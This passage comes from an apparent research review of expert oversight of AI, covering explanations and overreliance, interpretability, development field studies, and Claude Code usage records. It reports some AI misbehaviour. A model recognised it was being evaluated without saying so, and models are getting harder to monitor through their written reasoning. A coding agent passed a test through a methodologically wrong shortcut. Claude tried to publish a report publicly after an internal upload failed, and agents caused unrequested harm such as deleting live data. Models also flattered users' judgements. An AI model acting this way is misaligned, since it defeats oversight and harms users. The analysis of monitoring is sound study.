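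Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists still did best with the step-by-step format after the analysis adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. They also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the diagnosis alone and 78% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

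Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top. The researchers think the list may have made it harder to think of a sixth diagnosis. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have exposed many mistakes.

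The reasoning may have helped more by stopping radiologists from rejecting correct diagnoses. They followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time when they saw the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw only a diagnosis. In the error formula, *f* fell while *d* stayed roughly the same. But the estimates for wrong diagnoses are uncertain, because GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format.

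Radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained an error and 91% of the time when it did not. This is another reason to doubt that they used the reasoning as a check, since radiologists who were examining each step should have hesitated more over a faulty explanation.

A company can test whether reviewers use the content of explanations by scrambling some of them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test in ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the factors in the explanation and their supposed contributions to the recommended dose. If reviewers accept as many answers with scrambled explanations as with real ones, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation and ignoring its content.

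GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than any group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. Better explanations therefore did not produce synergy.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Explanations have done more to reduce overreliance on AI when they made its answers easier to check. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, unless the design forced people to think about them. In a 2023 study, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* summarises their experiments with online workers, who relied less on wrong predictions when the explanation was simpler than the task or when a correct answer paid more. It adds that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much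 less work than doing the task.

The difficulty of the decision also matters. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 200 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and explanations might even have increased overreliance for the hardest ones. This is unfortunate because people seldom need an explanation for a decision they could easily make themselves.

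Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. The leave clerk might need ten minutes to find the right paragraph in an 80-page policy and 20 seconds to read it, so a link to the paragraph saves her a lot of work. But the link lets her confirm only that the paragraph exists and supports the answer. To confirm that no other paragraph makes an exception, she would have to search the rest of the policy.

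Experts can reduce that burden in advance. If the leave specialists had recorded that paragraph 31 is an exception to paragraph 12, the software could show both whenever the assistant cited either one. The clerk would then see the exception without having to know it existed. This explanation would depend on the specialists' earlier work rather than on the language model describing its own reasoning correctly, so it would still fail if the specialists had missed the exception.

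Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed people answering factual questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources to confirm details, and were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when the sources contained helpful information. They also treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning. Readers can easily notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong, as the one based on paragraph 12 was.

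Giving people only part of an explanation may also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies in which participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, presumably because people had to complete the reasoning themselves.

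The leave assistant could do something similar by showing the clerk the relevant paragraphs and asking for her conclusion before revealing its draft. This would suit a small number of consequential questions, but a clerk with 1,000 drafts to read in a day would have no time to work out each conclusion herself. Both studies also used tasks that most people can do, so the method might help much less if the clerk does not understand the policy.

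### What experts want explained

In *Designing for AI Explainability in Clinical Context*, Gruen, Chari and colleagues consulted endocrinologists about a prototype for diabetes treatment while still designing the system, whereas developers often decide what a system will explain without asking its users. They found that clinicians needed many types of explanation, depending on their question. For example, a doctor might want to know which guideline supports a drug for one patient, and why the system preferred one drug to another for the next patient.

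Clinicians particularly want an explanation when the AI disagrees with them, according to *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a 2024 synthesis of interviews and similar studies. One clinician asked about an unexplained result, "How does it know?" Others thought demanding explanations was excessive because clinicians often cannot explain their own diagnoses. A hospital could accommodate both views by having the system give a detailed reason only when its result differs from the doctor's.

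Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (University of Edinburgh, 2024), examines why explanations so often fail experts. Her reviews of earlier research found that experts reject many explanations as too technical or as irrelevant to their task or field. She also warns of a widening gap between newer experts, who understand AI but have less experience of the field, and older ones, who have more experience but understand AI less. The same explanation is unlikely to suit both.

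Simkute studied scientists and software developers at work and concluded that experts need training, help when they start using a system, and continuing contact with its developers before they need explanations. She also proposed adapting explanations to the risk and time pressure of each decision. She based her framework on earlier research and workshops with interface designers, and did not test whether it reduces errors.

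Ehsan and Riedl suggest also telling users how other people have used the system. They imagine a salesperson named Aziz, who follows an AI's recommended price and loses the client. The system had shown him the factors behind its price, including costs and sales targets. It might have helped him more to know that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected its recommendation, or that a director had previously sold the product to this client at a loss because of the pandemic. In a study they cite, such information helped users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge how far to trust an AI.

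A note might tell the clerk that specialists had corrected six of the leave assistant's last ten answers about carrying over vacation days. She could read it in a few seconds, and the company could produce it without knowing how the model works internally. The note would be less helpful if the specialists had approved answers carelessly, because the errors they missed would make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

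Asking experts which explanations they want does not guarantee fewer mistakes. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment found the three explanation formats about equally helpful, but they followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with the list as with step-by-step reasoning. A company that consults its experts early still has to measure how many errors reviewers catch with each type of explanation.

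### Looking inside the model

A more ambitious approach is to look inside the model for the actual cause of an answer. A large language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. Their methods can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible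 explanations for neural networks whose connections are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so researchers can use it as a control to check whether a method finds more in a trained model.

Two leading interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models fully. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour and investigating its causes.

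*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. The researchers trained one model to describe activations and another to reconstruct them from the description. Both receive a greater reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The tool helped the researchers find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with other methods, which was important because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

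Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. He argues that researchers can already understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that ordinary design improvements made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He calls his broader view a working hypothesis.

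Even if he is right, a reviewer may not be able to use what researchers learn. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would help a student use ChatGPT for homework. The leave clerk would have the same trouble using that knowledge. But an engineer might use it to find out why the assistant keeps overlooking exceptions, and then fix the fault for every employee.

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is becoming less informative, although reading it seems like an easier form of oversight. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar trend across the most advanced models, based on the institute's own tests. A reviewer may therefore find every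 written step correct without having seen the step that determined the answer.

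## Field studies: domain experts inside development teams

Expert-in-the-loop oversight begins while developers are still deciding what a system should do. Researchers have studied this stage by interviewing development teams and observing them, sometimes for years. Most of the detailed studies date from 2019 to 2023 and concern systems that forecast sales, helped with hiring or read medical images. The technology has since changed, but the studies are still useful because experts' influence depended on whether developers could reach them and had any reason to listen, as well as on what the experts knew.

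### Experts as data collectors

Developers can rely on experts throughout a project without giving them any say in it. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 AI developers building systems for places with few resources. These systems depend on data from people like farmers and radiologists. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. They blamed poor data on the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

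Poor data could have other causes. A nurse who keeps leaving a question blank may be careless, or she may know that it makes no sense for her patients. Developers who assume she is careless will send her reminders, when asking her might have led them to change the form. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want experts to help create both the datasets and the models. They interviewed only developers, so their interviews are good evidence of how developers saw experts but not of how well the experts worked.

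Developers may also underestimate how much they ask of people in the field. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes an earlier study by Sambasivan and others, who interviewed more than 60 machine-learning practitioners on three continents. Projects often asked people in the field to collect extra data without giving them extra pay or time. In one case, anti-poaching teams reported that a deployed model's results were wrong, and the fault was in the dataset. The developers might have found the fault before deployment if they had worked with those teams earlier.

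### What expert labels leave out

Even highly qualified experts have little influence if developers want only labels from them. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, and observed 31 meetings about AI tools the department might adopt. They focused on five tools, including one that estimated children's bone age and one that outlined brain tumours.

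The developers had trained and tested these tools on "ground truth", meaning labels that people, in most cases qualified experts, had given to earlier images. All five tools were highly accurate by that measure but performed poorly in Urbanside's own trials. One manager complained that the tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it".

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what", the conclusion an expert reaches, from "know-how", the practices she uses to reach it. A label records only the conclusion. One tool judged breast cancer from a single mammogram, whereas radiologists combine several sources of information and can order an ultrasound or a biopsy when unsure. The parental-leave assistant's specialists could leave a similar gap if, for example, one phones payroll before marking an answer as correct, because the mark doesn't record the call.

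Urbanside's trials also relied on expert opinion, which makes some of the poor results harder to interpret. For the bone-age tool, Urbanside treated the average of two senior radiologists' estimates as the correct answer. Radiologists use different reference atlases, and the same radiologist may judge an X-ray differently on another day. A low score could therefore mean that the tool was wrong or, as one manager suspected, that Urbanside's standards differed from the developers'. Different standards are unlikely to explain some errors, such as an outline that included the scalp.

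The managers' main power was to refuse a tool. They could not easily have one improved, because US regulators required a new approval for any change to a model in clinical use. For their trial of a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency, the managers relabelled enlarged hearts from abnormal to normal, which changed how many patients moved up the queue. This was a decision about the tool's purpose, and the developers could not have settled it by collecting better labels, because it depended on which patients the department wanted to see sooner.

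### A hiring tool meant to work without experts

Developers sometimes discover during a project that they need experts. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of the development of a machine-learning system for choosing job candidates at a large international organisation. The original goal was to get the hiring experts "out the loop", on the theory that an algorithm could find the truth in data better than they could. The developers and experts ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

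Van den Broek and colleagues attribute the change to mutual learning. Working closely with the technology made both groups reflect on how they arrived at their knowledge, and the developers alternated between excluding expertise from the system and including it. For example, a hypothetical model trained on performance reviews might favour applicants who resemble the staff of one office, but someone in human resources might know that the manager there gives everybody top marks.

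In this account, the developers decided how much expertise went into the system. The experts still had some leverage, because a hiring system that ignored their field might have been useless to the organisation. For her doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, van den Broek (2022) followed the tool's vendor and its main client for three years and found that developing and using the technology in turn standardised work practices and altered values.

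None of this shows that the combined practice selected better employees. To find out, the organisation would have to compare people chosen in different ways, but it would never learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

### One company, two projects

*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) studies the AI team at a New York fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023, when it grew from ten developers to more than fifty. It compares two projects by the same developers, one that succeeded and one that failed.

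| | Distributing stock | Scheduling shop staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | May 2020 to May 2022 | July 2021 to December 2023 |
| **Experts** | Ten "allocators", whose main job was deciding how much stock each store received | About 180 store managers, who scheduled staff among many other duties |
| **How developers reached them** | The head of allocators told all ten to offer interview times | Through regional and district managers, one store at a time. Five of the nine managers they selected took part |
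| **What developers built** | Better sales forecasts, shown in the software that allocators already used | A tool to help the finance team set each store's payroll target |
| **Result** | Allocation decisions improved in a trial, and the company gave the tool to every allocator | A trial in 20 stores had no effect on revenue or costs, and the company scrapped the tool |

The allocators all gave much the same account of their work. They often overrode the sales forecasts because they thought their own estimates were better, so the developers had a clear problem to solve. When the developers proposed a new forecasting model, the allocators and their supervisor approved it.

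In the scheduling project, three groups wanted different things. The finance team wanted low payroll costs relative to sales. District managers wanted enough staff in the shop when customers were likely to come. Store managers wanted to keep their most experienced workers happy, and made sure those workers got a full 40 hours a week.

The company had a measure of success, "retail productivity", which compared a store's sales with its payroll costs. The farming cooperative in Anthropic's experiment with analysts had no such measure. But retail productivity did not settle what counted as success, because the store managers did not treat it as their goal. The finance team had already given them a spreadsheet that calculated the most hours they could schedule. One manager had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the limit was 1,814, and another admitted to adjusting the inputs until the spreadsheet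 showed the right ratio.

After nearly a year, the developers chose the finance team's proposal, mainly because that team was the most involved and the easiest to satisfy. Most of the developers expected the tool to fail, and store managers largely ignored it once it was finished.

The developers used the same methods for consulting experts in both projects, so poor technique probably does not explain the failure. But sales forecasting was also the easier task, because the problem is well defined and the developers could test their model on past sales. They might have built a good forecasting tool with much less consultation. Two projects are too few to separate the effect of the experts' contribution from that of the easier task.

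The project succeeded, but it also hurt the people who helped with it. One allocator had told the developers that with perfect forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore". By December 2023, the company employed about half as many allocators as before. Experts elsewhere who hear about this may share less with developers, and the company now has fewer people who would notice if the forecasts went wrong.

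### Vetoes, translators and the cost of time

The store managers had no formal veto over the scheduling tool, but they could refuse to use it. Such a refusal wastes work because it comes after the developers have finished. A formal veto at the proposal stage would have saved the company much of that work, though it might also have blocked every proposal, since each of the three groups had reasons to reject what the others wanted.

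The Expert Validation Framework requires experts to resolve their disagreements before a system goes ahead. That suits experts who interpret the same leave policy differently, or clinicians who disagree about a response but want the same thing for the patient. The groups at the fashion company had conflicting goals, and more discussion might not have helped. Someone with authority over both finance and the shops would have had to decide which goal came first.

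Giving experts more power can also make a system worse. Narayanan and colleagues cite research in which data scientists agreed to experts' requests for bad practices, such as looking at an experiment's results before all the data had arrived, to keep the experts cooperative. A leave specialist should be able to stop the assistant from giving a wrong answer about adoption leave, but not to remove test questions that the assistant fails.

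Experts and developers often need someone to translate between them. One allocator said that deciding to override a forecast was a feeling that comes with experience. The developers could not program that feeling, but they could improve the forecasts that allocators felt they should override. The head of allocators helped because he understood the work and could tell his staff to take part.

A translator can also mislead. The developers first heard about scheduling from the finance team, who suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to schedule efficiently. The developers adopted this as their working theory before meeting any store managers. If the leave assistant's developers spoke only to the payroll department, they might likewise conclude that employees ask too many questions, when the problem is an unclear policy.

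Time was a further obstacle. On a visit to a store in Los Angeles, the developers waited almost half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager. Two hours with each of the 180 store managers would have taken 360 hours, or nine working weeks, for a task the managers considered minor.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest giving developers some formal authority, such as a deadline for experts to answer meeting requests, or appointing product managers with some authority over the experts. Either change would help developers get appointments without giving the experts a say in what the developers build. A deadline also would not free a store manager from her other work.

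### Clinicians who designed the workflow

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch came closer to expert-in-the-loop oversight than the other projects. Sepsis is an overreaction of the immune system to infection that can cause organ failure and death. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how the team defined sepsis using data the hospital had in real time, then trained a model on 42,000 hospital stays to predict which patients would meet that definition within four hours. Meanwhile, clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out together what staff should do with the predictions.

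According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the group designed the workflow for its sepsis system in 2016, and the system went live in November 2018. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) had contributors from emergency medicine, hospital IT, engineering and social research, among other fields.

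The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that the hospital has since doubled its compliance with a national standard for treating sepsis in the first three hours, which includes taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics promptly. That is a large change in how staff treated patients, but two things limit what we can conclude from it about the value of involving clinicians.

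The Sepsis Watch evaluation had no comparison group. All 32,003 patients were in a single group, according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. Compliance with the CMS sepsis bundle might have improved because of the model, the workflow, or the attention that a major project drew to sepsis. Better compliance also may not save lives. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports a systematic review that found no evidence of a link between compliance with the bundle and lower mortality.

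*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) later tested the model on patient data from the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. This kind of test measures how well the model predicts sepsis, but not what the workflow adds. To measure the workflow's effect, researchers could give several hospitals the same model and randomly choose which also get a workflow designed by their own clinicians.

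Observation alone cannot replace such a trial. A hospital that gives clinicians years to design a workflow probably also has more money, better data and managers who are more patient than one that does not, and any of these could improve the results. How readily people adopt a system is not a reliable sign of its quality either. Sara Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study of a large fashion company in which employees were more likely to accept advice from an algorithm they could not interpret. Observation can still reveal how a project went wrong. For example, a comparison of average results would have missed the store managers' spreadsheet.

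### Biologists and coding agents

Field studies of experts working with AI agents are still rare. Passi and Singh describe how scientists in their computational biology laboratory test agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Biologists and computer scientists turn ordinary laboratory work into tasks, write criteria for success and examine what the agents did.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists, who called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

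For example, suppose four flies speed up by 1, 3, 4 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 4, and an agent that used only the third fly would also report 4. If it used only the fourth, it would report 8, twice the true effect. The scientists could guard against this by requiring a separate figure for every fly, but they learned they needed the rule only after an agent had made this kind of mistake.

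Lebovitz and colleagues found much the same problem in radiology. The permitted margin reflected whether an answer was right, but not the practice that makes an answer trustworthy. This problem matters more with agents, which choose their own method each time.

Reading a full log of what an agent does is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, the log would take half an hour to read.

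The laboratory's lead researcher, called Ryo in the study, relies on quick checks that draw on his knowledge of flies. When an agent analyses how a fly walks, he first looks at a graph of the fly's left and right front legs. If the two lines do not alternate, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds but misses subtler mistakes. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks normal.

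These scientists had more control than most of the experts in the earlier studies, because they chose the task, set the criteria and judged the results. But they had no say in how AI companies developed the agents. Urbanside's radiologists were in a similar position with tools from outside vendors. An organisation that builds on another developer's general-purpose model can let its experts decide what to use the model for, which data to give it and when to reject it, but those experts usually can't decide how the developer trains it.

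### Oversight as a relationship between people

Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people around an AI system, not only on how one reviewer interacts with it. She holds that professionals develop expertise through their dealings with others and do not simply carry it from place to place, just as a teacher is a teacher only in relation to the people she teaches. Banks discusses professionals' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people their decisions affect.

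Banks warns that professionals who work with AI may consult their colleagues less because the system's answers seem accurate and certain. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. She expects this to make professionals less tolerant of criticism. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether professionals stopped asking colleagues for advice.

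She also wants developers to study how professionals work and interact instead of only consulting individual experts. The scheduling project supports this, since no single store manager could have explained why the company's shops scheduled staff so differently. But it suggests that good relationships need support from the organisation. The developers tried to build such relationships in both projects and succeeded where a supervisor could give the experts time and a reason to take part.

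Banks's argument suggests that the leave assistant could keep specialists from learning about unusual questions, a loss that no error rate would measure. Before the company had the assistant, a clerk with an odd question might have asked a leave specialist. If she now gets her answer from a confidently worded draft, the specialist never hears the question and has no reason to add it to the specification.

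## Deployed systems: usage records, cases and surveys

Companies that run AI systems can record how often reviewers approve an output, how long they take and when they step in. These records come from people doing their own work, whereas the trials of expert reviewers used invented tasks and planted errors. But the records seldom show which outputs were wrong, so they are more useful for studying what reviewers do than for estimating how many mistakes they miss.

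Some of the most detailed published records concern Claude Code. Anthropic sells this programming agent and decides what to publish about it.

### Approving every step, or letting the agent run

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

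Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent instead, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session, so the heaviest users may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

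The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most are short enough to watch, but the longest run too long for that. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, with a share of 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so these figures are upper limits. However, some customers may check results later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Of the sampled actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

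The agent can also involve a person by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the model detects that a request is unclear, but it doesn't prevent mistakes the model makes confidently, such as the parental-leave assistant's fluent answer to a question nobody had prepared it for.

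### A safeguard that users switched off

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they are careless, because if 98 of 100 commands are harmless, an attentive user will approve about 98. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, although they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

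Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue would predict. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful.

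The permission system was itself a limit that Anthropic had fixed in advance, but many users got round it. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether. A company that relied on permission requests as its safeguard could have had none in many sessions, without any attack or technical fault.

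In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers from asking the user for approval to an automated check that blocks risky actions. In one case inside the company, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website, and the check blocked it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

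The new automated check also fails sometimes, letting through 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. Anthropic then had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen which mode to work in, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the comparison can't establish that the check caused the difference. Serious harm did, however, get past both the check and the people approving actions manually. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

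In February, Anthropic took the rise in interruptions as a sign that users were actively monitoring the agent. In August, when it had a replacement to offer, it concluded that many users were approving requests by reflex. These accounts are in tension, but both could be true of the same person, who might approve 40 routine requests without reading them and then stop the agent when she sees it editing the wrong file.

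### Does expertise help the person directing the agent?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. By this definition, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she states exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it mishandles.

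The strictest measure was "verified success", which required Claude to judge that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript to contain firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. The rates in the table are adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
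|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. If the same is true of leave policy, a company might get most of the benefit from someone with a good working knowledge of it and save its senior specialist for the hardest questions. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

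These are correlations, and the way Anthropic measured them could exaggerate the effect. The same model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes smoothly has fewer chances to look confused. The measure could also hide some of the benefit, because a novice may thank the agent for a wrong answer, which counts as confirmation, while an expert's objection to the mistake counts as evidence of failure. Anthropic could not follow what happened to the work afterwards. Passing tests does not prove that the work is correct either, as the biologists found when an agent passed with data from a single fruit fly.

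Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, but the records don't separate what an expert contributes before the work from what she contributes after it. For example, if an accountant both writes a specification and checks the output, her success could be due to either.

Experts are best able to judge the work, but they also delegate more of it and so have more to read. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. At 240 words a minute, reading all the output from one instruction would take the expert 13 minutes and the novice two and a half.

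### A term of reviewing conversations

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 students on a university statistics course. The tutors had time to read the conversations, but nobody had told them clearly what to look for. Each was required to read five conversations a week. If they all did so for 12 weeks, without overlap, they would have covered 480 of the 2,493 interactions, or about one in five.

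All the tutors knew statistics well enough to teach it, but they struggled to decide how the assistant should behave, such as how much of a solution it should give away. One tutor noticed that he had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as desirable in another. Several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well reviewers detect errors until someone has decided what counts as an error. They think the teaching team or another responsible body has to decide this, because a better interface would not settle it. This is a practical reason for experts to write a specification even where the main safeguard is output review.

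Of the features the researchers added to the interface in week 9, tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, for instance by length. But such a filter could weaken oversight, because tutors who pick the conversations that look interesting may miss mistakes in the others. Errors found in hand-picked conversations also don't indicate how often the assistant is wrong overall, so a company should still assign some conversations at random.

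The tutors' comments changed the assistant only once, when the researchers turned recurring complaints into new instructions to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to the results. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the tutors' reviews had no effect on the assistant for two months.

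### Doctors who signed denials in batches

The US health insurer Cigna had qualified doctors sign its decisions but gave them almost no time to consider each one, according to an investigation that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published in March 2023. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") checked the test or treatment on each claim against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who signed denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

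Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Cigna's targets in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article that the doctors' group PNHP republished. Some of Cigna's doctors had complained that four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

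One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had bone pain. A $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would be hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. More time for reviews would not have fully solved the problem, since the second doctor reviewed the case and still got it wrong.

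Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce 15,000 appeals and leave 285,000 that nobody examined again. Appeals are therefore a poor way to measure the reviewers' errors. A congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, cited figures in which about 80% of appealed denials were reversed. Those figures did not come from PxDx claims, and people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

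Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. The checks happen after treatment, so the company says they don't deny anyone care, and that a denied claim can be resubmitted with an updated diagnosis code. In a court filing by both sides, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

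This defence resembles the argument for EITL, since it relies on medical knowledge written into the rules before any claim arrived. If the rules are sound and the codes are right, most denials need little further thought. But the rules cannot cover every patient, and a doctor who never opens the file is unlikely to recognise the exceptions.

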